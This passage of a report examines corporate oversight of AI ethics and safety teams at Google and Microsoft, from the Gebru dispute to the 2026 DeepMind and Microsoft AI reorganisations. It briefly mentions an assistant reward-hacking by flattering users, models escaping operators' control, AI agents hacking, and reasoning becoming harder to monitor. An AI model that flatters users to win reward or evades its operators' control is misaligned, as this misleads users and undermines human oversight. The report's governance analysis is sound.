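Gebru had offered to leave, but the offer was conditional, and she meant to agree on a later date when she returned from holiday. Kacholia replied that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", and gave a disciplinary reason, saying that parts of the message to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google's account may explain why Gebru would have left eventually if neither side gave way, but her account better explains why she lost her job that night.

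### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean wrote to staff the next day that the paper had not met Google's "bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. For example, he said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but not later work that made them much more efficient, and raised the problem of bias without taking account of recent methods for reducing it.

MIT Technology Review obtained the submitted draft, which had 128 references. The draft mentioned several attempts to shrink models and measure their biases, but argued that these were not enough. Dean's complaint was therefore about how much attention the authors gave to solutions. He had some grounds for it, since a reader who remembers only the 284-tonne figure will overestimate the emissions from ordinary training. The published version can't settle whether the complaint was fair, because the authors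 were still checking sources for that version in January 2021.

Even if Dean was right, his objections were reasons to revise the paper. Gebru had asked how to do that, and Bender said she was open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Kacholia would have accepted removing the Google authors' names, but that would only have kept Google's name off the paper, without correcting any omissions. A company may reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers poor, but it may also want to avoid seeming to criticise its own product.

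The conference's reviewers accepted the paper nine days after Gebru left, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and omits the names of the three other Google authors.

None of this shows that Dean dismissed AI's risks in general. He had encouraged Gebru to think about the possible harms of language models. When Google introduced BERT to journalists in 2019, one asked if it would learn sexist language. Dean, citing the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru, answered that the company checked for such things before launching products. After the dispute he told the ethics researchers that when they raised a problem they should discuss solutions too. Google said he meant existing techniques and did not expect them to invent new ones. His criticism of the paper was consistent with that attitude. He was also judging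 criticism of a technology he had helped to develop. On his Google research page, *Jeffrey Dean*, he dates his work on language models to 2007.

Catastrophic risk played no part in the dispute. Gebru had written years earlier that she was not worried about machines taking over the world, so on that subject she was closer to LeCun than to many safety researchers.

### Earlier disputes over discrimination

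By the time of the paper, Gebru and Mitchell had been in conflict with Dean for two years over the treatment of women and Black employees. In late 2018 Gebru and another researcher, Katherine Heller, reported that a man in Dean's division faced accusations of sexual harassment at another institution. At a meeting soon afterwards, Gebru and Mitchell told Dean that managers left women out of discussions and gave them lower positions than less-qualified men. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Dean was sceptical but promised to look into the harassment claims.

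About a month after the first report, Dean put the accused man in charge of an important research project. Dean dismissed him in July 2019 for what people familiar with the matter called "leadership issues". The man then threatened legal action, and Google's lawyers advised the women who had reported him to hire their own lawyers. Google said it began investigating as soon as it received reports about the man, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg were inaccurate.

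Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that people avoided certain technical topics because they feared an argument about race or gender. Gebru did not deny that a dispute on a mailing list in 2020 had become heated, but said it made people pay attention to how Google treated her and other women.

These disputes help explain why Google handled the paper so badly. Other researchers said managers often objected to papers about AI but authors could usually satisfy them. Gebru got little chance to do so. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld details of the review partly because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. Google's stated reason for ending her employment immediately was an email mostly about diversity.

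They don't explain why anyone objected to the paper. Mitchell and three less prominent colleagues were also authors, and Kacholia wanted their names removed too. An employee with experience of the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Some people at Google suspected instead that other responsible-AI teams, with closer ties to products, thought Gebru's group was intruding on their work. It is still not known who first objected, but Dean called the rejection a decision that "Megan [Kacholia] and I ultimately made".

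The reporting line caused harm because it involved Dean in both conflicts. He had heard Gebru's complaints about discrimination and defended his management against some of them, and then he and Kacholia decided whether Gebru's research could be published. Samy Bengio, the manager she trusted, had no power to overrule them. A different reporting line could have given her someone else to appeal to, though product leaders could still have objected.

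Gebru's previous job, at Microsoft, offers a rough comparison. While there, she published evidence that the company's face-analysis service was inaccurate for Black women, and she gave her managers little warning. A product manager questioned her about the study, and the laboratory then promoted a newspaper article about it. Microsoft was known for keeping its research division relatively separate from its business. That separation may explain only part of its response, because face analysis also mattered much less to Microsoft than search does to Google.

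### Mitchell's dismissal and the new management

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. On 9 December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to examine how she came to leave. In an email quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that the company had to "accept responsibility" for the fact that a prominent Black woman had left unhappily. Gebru objected that he had not apologised for what Google did to her. A week later her team asked him to reinstate her and to remove Kacholia from their reporting line.

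Mitchell believed that racism and sexism were behind Gebru's removal. She wrote a program to search her work email for notes she had kept of discrimination. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg that she had been sending herself emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination.

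When Google suspended Mitchell's access, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said it was concerned about retaliation. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a real rule and still be punished more harshly because she has embarrassed the company. An outsider would need to know how Google treated other employees who copied similar files to judge whether that happened here. None of Google's stated reasons concerned the quality of her research or any disagreement about AI, but she would probably not have searched her email in this way if Google had not removed Gebru.

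The day before, Google had announced it would put most of its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. She was a vice-president of engineering and one of the company's most senior Black leaders. She also sat on an internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology, and had told Gebru in 2020 that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper sounded interesting. Members of the Ethical AI team learned of the change from a news report, according to VentureBeat.

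Fortune reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers, which met one of the team's demands. Croak, their new manager, had more seniority and a wider remit, but she reported to Dean, who had rejected the paper, so appeals against her decisions would still go to him. Gebru told VentureBeat it was "incredibly hurtful" to see Croak legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done. Croak said that researchers disagreed about whose definitions of fairness and safety to use, and that she wanted them to discuss it more diplomatically.

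Google responded to its crisis by enlarging and further centralising its team, whereas Meta broke up its central team in 2023. Centralisation protects a team's independence only if the executive it ultimately reports to will tolerate criticism.

The reorganisation took the Ethical AI team away from Samy Bengio. He resigned on 6 April after 14 years at Google, and later joined Apple. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that his farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute. It is reasonable to suppose that losing part of his job and two colleagues he had publicly supported influenced his decision, but he did not say so. After he left, the team had lost every manager between its researchers and Kacholia.

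### Publication review as a means of control

Google had been cautious about ethics papers long before 2020. Managers delayed its first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they discussed whether the company should say anything publicly about discrimination by software. Mitchell's first Google paper was about recognising smiles equally well in people of different races and sexes. She chose smiles partly because they seemed harmless, but she still went through several rounds of meetings with lawyers.

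After Gebru left, Google made its review of sensitive research more formal. In February 2021 Dean gave the company's lawyers a permanent role in it. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would also need more advice from product teams and other specialists. According to VentureBeat, Reuters had reported shortly after Gebru's exit that Google asked researchers to take a positive tone when writing about sensitive topics.

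A company has good reasons to check papers. Researchers may reveal trade secrets or personal data without noticing, and a product team may know that a criticism is out of date. But the same reviewers can also remove a criticism because it embarrasses the company. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that lawyers had done this to another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology.

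Edits of this kind are harder to detect than a dismissal. Thousands of people heard about "Stochastic Parrots" because Gebru refused to withdraw it quietly. When an author accepts a lawyer's changes, outsiders see only the finished paper and may assume it reflects the author's independent judgement. Authors may also stop proposing subjects they expect to cause trouble, which leaves no edits to detect.

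Control over data can have the same effect. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to test whether data published by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, showed that software detected pedestrians with darker skin less reliably. Google's lawyers told her team to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed. Work continued after she left, but Waymo would decide whether the researchers could publish the results. If it refused, the public might never learn whether the software had a flaw that could injure people. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable, meaningful and accurate.

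### The promise to double the team

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding, but she gave no date for either. When Emerging Tech Brew followed up in June 2022 for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, Google would not give a timetable or say how many people it had added. Croak said only that the company was continuing to expand its teams and increase its investment.

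Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had been a senior researcher on the Ethical AI team, said the promised doubling to 200 researchers "definitely hasn't happened". She had left in February 2022 to join a research institute that Gebru founded, so she had reason to be critical and no inside view of the months since. But Google could have refuted her by giving the current headcount, and it chose not to. The company had also said in 2021 that hundreds of people already worked on responsible AI. It must have counted them differently from the 200 researchers, which makes the promise harder to check. On the available evidence, Google had not kept it by early 2022.

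Hiring more researchers would not have given the team much more power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division, told Emerging Tech Brew that search, advertising and YouTube had no obligation to ask the team for an ethics review. YouTube and the team that filters explicit search results asked voluntarily, because they heard from customers when something went wrong. Lemoine thought Google was "heading in the right direction", although the company had just put him on paid leave. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said that combining five or six teams had made it easier to cooperate and to spread tools such as model cards across the company.

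Former staff were less satisfied with the publication process. Hanna said that Croak encouraged the team to continue its research, but that getting a paper approved was difficult and the outcome depended heavily on who reviewed it. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process since Gebru's departure.

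## Google in 2026: the DeepMind responsibility team moves to global affairs

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams in the company's research division, where Gebru and Mitchell had worked, into Google DeepMind. He explained in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In late August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people who did responsibility work from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles public policy and lobbying. Three weeks earlier Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had given up running the laboratory day to day.

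### The leadership change

Alphabet announced on 5 August that Hassabis would become its chief scientist and DeepMind's chair. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would lead the lab as senior vice president and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, as well as advanced research and the Gemini app. Google abolished the title of DeepMind chief executive, which Hassabis had held.

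An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Hassabis would have few direct reports and would study how artificial general intelligence might affect society. He thus moved from managing DeepMind to a mainly advisory role.

Jeff Dean left Google at the same time. He and three other prominent engineers started Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate machine-learning research and is partly funded by Google. Dean was DeepMind's chief scientist and had helped lead the development of Gemini. Hassabis has a different job at the parent company, with a title Reuters calls newly created, although Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) describes him as Dean's replacement.

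Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to influence what happened next. Pichai said he and Hassabis had discussed such a role for a long time. Alphabet did not explain the timing of the change, but DeepMind was having a bad year. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that two of the laboratory's best-known researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic in June. One engineer told her that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

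Senior managers in Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion, according to a Reuters source, who expected him to steer Gemini towards products. None of these accounts attributes the change to a dispute about safety.

### What the responsibility team did

Helen King, a DeepMind vice-president, led the responsibility team. Its members tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), which summarised the Journal's report. The team therefore combined work that other companies often divide between a safety team and a responsible-AI team.

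Tests for weapons risks usually measure whether a model gives someone useful help that they could not easily find elsewhere. Testers need access to the model before release, preferably to a version without its safeguards. If they see only the finished product, they can learn from a refusal that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

Research on users deals with harms that users may not notice. One example in The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind* is what Iason Gabriel calls "social reward hacking", in which an assistant flatters people because its training rewarded it for pleasing them. A product manager could easily disagree with researchers about this fault, because people may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them. It is unclear whether Gabriel's group was part of the team that moved.

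King also helped review other people's projects. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, as it stood in March 2026, names her and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as joint chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that checked DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. In February 2025, Google had removed from those principles its promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The council could still advise against a military project, but it could no longer cite a written promise that the project would break.

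### The transfer and the staff's objections

Google told staff about the transfer in an internal email, which the Journal saw. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) said the transfer would take place in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation.

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff also feared it would be harder to spot threats in new models. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down, according to Shopifreaks' summary.

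King answered with assurances about access to models, computing power, headcount and the publication of research, according to a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better shape safety across its models and products.

King's assurances addressed most of the staff's concerns, but she may not be able to keep every assurance herself. Kavukcuoglu's laboratory trains the models, so his staff can presumably decide how early the testers see a new one. The team's headcount will depend on the budget of a division whose main work is not testing AI. An assurance about access would be more convincing as a written rule, such as one requiring that the testers receive each model a fixed number of weeks before launch.

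There is a reasonable case for the transfer, because the testers no longer work for the executive whose releases they might delay, and Kavukcuoglu had taken over a laboratory that was already late with its most important model. In 2023, by contrast, Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff into its generative AI product team.

But global affairs has its own interests, so the move could replace one conflict of interest with another. Suppose the testers find that a new model gives useful help with a dangerous virus while their colleagues are telling legislators that Google's voluntary safeguards are sufficient. The finding wouldn't delay a launch that global affairs is responsible for, but it would undermine the division's argument, and a manager might want to soften the finding or keep it private. King's assurance about publication may therefore be as important as the one about access.

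Google had put ethics reviewers in global affairs before, when its Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) worked in that division and checked projects against the AI Principles. OODA Loop (2024) relayed a report that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it, though a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form. Three months later, Pichai announced that other responsible-AI staff would move closer to the models. In its reported explanation for the 2026 transfer, Google did not say why that closeness had become less important.

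DeepMind had also put one vice-president in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue*. Some safety staff may therefore have already reported to a policy executive, although that executive worked inside the laboratory.

There appears to be no public account of how the responsibility team has worked since September, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the staff's fears were justified or whether King's assurances held.

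### The safety research that stayed

DeepMind kept its technical AGI safety teams. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads them. He also led an AGI Safety Council that worked with King's council on extreme risks from future systems. The team that left had tested whether models would help with weapons of mass destruction, so Google did not simply keep work on catastrophic risk in the laboratory and move work on present harms elsewhere.

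Legg has been outspoken about safety since the leadership change. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Financial Times, describes his warning that AI's abilities are growing very quickly and must not outrun safety measures. He thought it was worth considering a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the release of the most advanced models. Legg puts the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

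He also became one of three leaders of the DeepMind Institute, with Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported its launch on 16 September. In one of the institute's first essays, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model because its reasoning had become harder for people to follow. They argued that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation might help.

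The essay shows that DeepMind's safety researchers can publish criticism of advanced models, but the model it criticized was a competitor's. An essay about the same fault in Gemini would be a better test of their freedom to publish, as Gebru's paper was in 2020.

Several safety researchers have left DeepMind, though there is no evidence that the transfer caused any of their departures. Josh Engels left the AGI safety team in August for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In September Bilal Chughtai announced he had resigned from similar work. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI "has the potential to kill us". According to The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, he wanted companies to slow down and coordinate, while Engels feared they would let AI build its own successors before anyone knew how to do so safely. Both objected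 to the direction of the whole industry, and Engels said he had enjoyed working at DeepMind.

Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind's AI safety team in June over a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that Turner had argued against the contract inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Dean, then still chief scientist, as an ally. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, apparently Turner's own account, says that he sent a proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that it stalled there until Google signed. This is one side of the story, and Hassabis may have had good reasons to consult policy experts. But it suggests that a researcher could take an ethical objection directly to the head of the laboratory and its outcome could still depend on the policy staff.

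### Who approves a model

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models. Staff look for "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, they prepare safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

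Since September 2025, Google has also required safety cases before it uses some models widely inside the company, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. A model that escapes its operators' control could do serious damage even before any customer has used it.

Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Products built on those models go through separate reviews. An AGI Futures Council includes senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, but the update gives the forum the power to approve models.

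The forum is probably the governance body the framework requires, at least for public releases. If so, the laboratory that builds Gemini also decides whether it is safe enough to release. Google does not appear to have published the forum's membership, so it is unclear whether Kavukcuoglu, Legg or King has a vote. Meta's framework gives its chief AI officer a similar conflict of interest, but outsiders know who is responsible.

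*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a critique of the April update, praised the update's stronger security standard but called its new governance section "thin". It also objected that the framework relied on Google's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

The transfer could make that judgement better or worse. A safety case relies partly on tests for biological or chemical risks, and the people who run those tests now work outside the laboratory that makes the decision. They may find it easier to report bad news about Gemini. But they could also lose contact with the engineers, and a forum in another division may overrule their objections more easily.

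### Hassabis's views and his loss of control

Hassabis disagrees with LeCun about how soon machines will match human intelligence and how much preparation that requires. He told Mint in *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* that he expected AGI within two to three years. In Dublin in October, he called recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots" and said incidents could become major within a few years unless companies and governments did more to secure their systems, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026).

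He wants an international body to certify AI systems, with checks that become stricter as the risks grow. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that he had proposed to political leaders a US-led version modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. He also told Mint that it was irresponsible to raise problems without trying to solve them. Dean had told Google's ethics researchers much the same after the dispute with Gebru.

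Hassabis gave up operational control in the same month that the Journal reported the responsibility team's transfer. No public evidence shows that one caused the other. The memos of 5 August do not mention the team, and Hassabis does not seem to have commented on its move. He may have approved the transfer while he still ran DeepMind, or Pichai, Kavukcuoglu or someone in global affairs may have decided on it after he stepped back.

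Hassabis's new post reduces what he can do for safety staff in either division. He can advise Kavukcuoglu and take a concern to Pichai, but he no longer runs the laboratory that trains Gemini and approves its release. In 2020, by contrast, Dean had enough authority over Google's ethics researchers to block their paper.

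## Microsoft: Eric Horvitz and the closure of the Ethics and Society team

Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Two years later he helped found Aether, a committee that advised the company's executives on AI ethics. In March 2023 Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, a team that worked with product designers, but kept Aether and the office that writes its AI policy.

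### Horvitz on losing control of AI

Horvitz made his 2015 remarks in a video after winning the Feigenbaum Prize for AI research, according to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*. The previous December, the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that thinking machines could "spell the end of the human race". Asked about the fear of losing control of AI, Horvitz said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He said developers would be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems, according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

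That was a prediction about people's behaviour, and a company that agreed with it would still need staff to take the precautions. Headlines such as City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* left out the condition. Journalists also overstated Horvitz's position by calling him the chief of Microsoft Research. An editor's note above his reflections on the prize describes him as managing director of its Redmond laboratory.

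In 2009, as president of the association that awards the prize, Horvitz brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's long-term future. According to the encyclopedia article *Eric Horvitz*, he said afterwards that scientists must study and respond to concerns about AI escaping human control.

Later in 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that they doubted a machine could improve itself in a runaway chain reaction, because some problems stay hard however clever the program. They worried more about software errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow an instruction literally without grasping what the person wanted. A video about their column gives the human example of the US Forest Service, which tried to put out every forest fire after a huge one in 1910. Dead wood built up and made later fires worse, and a machine told to minimise fires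 could make the same mistake.

In May 2023 Horvitz and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By then Horvitz evidently thought the danger deserved attention, however likely he considered it. He did not support the six-month pause in AI development that other researchers had proposed, and told Fortune he would rather see more research.

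### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Aether began in 2017 as a committee of researchers, engineers and policy staff, with Horvitz as its chair. It helped draft the AI principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018, and its working groups studied subjects such as bias and reliability. Aether could only advise executives, but Horvitz said in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its recommendations. In other cases Microsoft made the sale but limited what the customer could do with the technology.

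The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in 2019, writes the company's rules, known as the Responsible AI Standard, and oversees reviews of the riskiest products. Its leader, Natasha Crampton, was previously the lawyer for Aether, Horvitz's committee, which also supplied some of the office's ideas. Horvitz did not run the office.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* explains which products need a "sensitive use" review. A team must refer a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

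- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, as when software decides who gets health care first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

Staff have handled more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in the year to June 2026.

One published case is Copilot Health, a service that answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. The two main dangers its developers and the Office of Responsible AI identified were that answers might rest on poor sources and that Copilot might answer before it had the important facts. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which can cause a blood clot. The developers designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, and to favour sources that meet published standards of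 credibility. More than 250 clinicians helped to test it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States, which reflected the demographics of the people in its pre-launch research.

The review ended in a release with safeguards and a restricted audience. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, went through a similar review, and its developers made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised. Microsoft chose both examples, and neither includes a serious disagreement. In its account of the programme, Microsoft also does not say how many products were refused or who decides if a product team rejects the office's advice.

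Microsoft separately reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that year. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign requirements, much as in Meta's automated risk review. Microsoft says it added quality checks to this process.

### The Ethics and Society team

Ethics and Society belonged to Microsoft's Cognition group, which researched and built AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes the team's work and closure, based on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of a staff meeting.

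The Ethics and Society team turned general principles into design decisions. A former employee said people would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed. It also invented Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do and discussed it during development.

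In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E model. Testers found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images that were almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. In a memo, the team warned that this could threaten artists' incomes and damage Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for their name.

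Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it did not identify any.

### The 2022 cut and the 2023 closure

Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022, the same month it launched Bing Image Creator. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, then told the staff at a meeting that the pressure was "very very high" from Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. As a result, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

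One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft had done to society. He replied that he probably would not, because "the pressures remain the same". He also said the team was "evolving", with more of its work moving into individual product teams. A year later, Meta made a similar argument for dispersing its Responsible AI team.

Most of the staff who left the team moved elsewhere in Microsoft. Those who remained said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. The company's argument for embedding staff in product teams explains the October transfers, but not the job cuts in March.

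On a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz described a way to think about such pressure, using decision theory to estimate whether it is worth pausing to collect more data before acting. Suppose a product will earn $10 million if it is sound but lose $50 million if it has a serious flaw, and there is a 10% chance of a flaw. Launching immediately is worth $4 million on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). If a test would reveal any flaw in time to cancel the launch, testing first is worth $9 million on average minus the cost of the delay, so the company should test if the delay costs less than $5 million.

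Microsoft's executives had reason to think delay would be very expensive. The company had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Executives who calculated the cost of delay this way could leave out losses to other people, such as artists. The team's memo described harm to artists as a risk to the brand, which gave executives a commercial reason to include it.

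### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI over the previous six years. It called the closed team's work "trailblazing". In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later it said the total was more than 400, with more than half working full time.

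Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, suggested that Microsoft must have asked itself whether a company could focus too much on AI ethics. That is unlikely as a general explanation, because later headcounts show that Microsoft kept hiring people to work on the subject.

But the employees were complaining about the kind of work Microsoft had lost, which the totals don't measure. Lawyers who interpret regulations and engineers who build content filters both count as responsible-AI staff, but they don't necessarily work with designers early enough to change a product's basic idea. One employee said the closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products. To refute that claim, Microsoft would have had to say how many of its 350 responsible-AI staff did that kind of work.

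### Responsible AI and Suleyman's division in 2026

Crampton still leads the Office of Responsible AI as chief responsible AI officer. Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, lead the Responsible AI Council, a group of senior managers that sits above her office and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Scott therefore helps supervise the company's precautions. He can change a product schedule, but he may not want to, since Montgomery had named him as a source of the pressure to launch quickly.

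The council's policies reach product groups through division leaders and "champions", employees who help colleagues apply the Standard. A board committee follows the programme's progress. The champions do some of what Ethics and Society did, but Microsoft's description does not make clear how much time they spend on it or whether their product managers can overrule them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes governance as increasingly tied to engineers' ordinary work, which is what Montgomery promised in 2022.

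Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, reports to Nadella and runs Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own large models. In March 2026 Nadella moved Copilot to other executives so that Suleyman could focus on models and superintelligence, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. Ali Farhadi leads the superintelligence team under Suleyman and told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency.

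Suleyman's division has to follow the Standard, and the Office of Responsible AI reviewed Copilot Health, which the division's health team developed. The division also does some of its own safety work, including building a system for testing image models after it released its first image model. Microsoft has not said publicly what would happen if Suleyman wanted to release a major model and Crampton's office objected. Suleyman reports to Nadella, the chief executive, so Nadella would probably have to decide.

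In September 2026 the division published its own draft rules for how models should behave. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* reports that in the 15,000-word document, the division rejects a race to build an all-purpose superintelligence and accepts that safety may require less capable models. The draft forbids models from evading human oversight or helping with weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft was not yet using it in training and planned to apply a revised version from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

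Suleyman is much more worried than Horvitz was in 2015. *O alerta de chefe da Microsoft sobre a IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports that he told the BBC companies could create a "silicon species" that competes with people for resources if they build AI that sets its own goals and owns property. In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, although *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) noted that Microsoft was still adding agents to Windows. Suleyman also considers consciousness biological, while Horvitz thought machines could achieve it.

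He is still competing despite his fears. In October he told employees that Microsoft had a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. As head of the division, he has more direct power than Horvitz to impose delays because of his concerns.

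### Whether Horvitz's support protected anyone

Aether and the Office of Responsible AI, the bodies closest to Horvitz, survived the 2023 cuts that closed Ethics and Society, the team closest to products. There is no public evidence that Horvitz defended the two surviving bodies against closure, or that anyone proposed closing them, though the pattern could suggest that his support mattered. There is also no sign that he managed Ethics and Society or had a say in its closure. Montgomery attributed the 2022 reorganisation to pressure from Scott and Nadella.

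The Office of Responsible AI had other protection because Microsoft needs someone to interpret AI laws, and its staff analysed more than 100 enacted or proposed ones for the latest version of the Standard. Salespeople need the office too, because nearly 30% of recent sensitive-use cases involved systems built for particular customers. Aether probably cost little to keep, since a committee can draw on people who already have other jobs. Ethics and Society depended on the managers whose products it might slow down and had no comparable legal or commercial role.

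Horvitz may have had the most influence early on, when he helped establish the principles and reviews that others later took over. Microsoft's 2026 description of how it governs AI does not mention him or Aether. The committee may still advise executives informally, but the Office of Responsible AI no longer appears to depend on it.

Horvitz is willing to speak publicly on sensitive subjects. Exame's *Cortes de Trump em universidades ameaçam liderança dos EUA em IA* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he criticised the Trump administration's cuts to university research when most technology executives were avoiding such criticism. He appears to have made no public statement about the closure of Ethics and Society, so it is unclear whether he accepted it or objected in private.

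## OpenAI: chief scientists who warned of AI risk and safety teams that were reorganised

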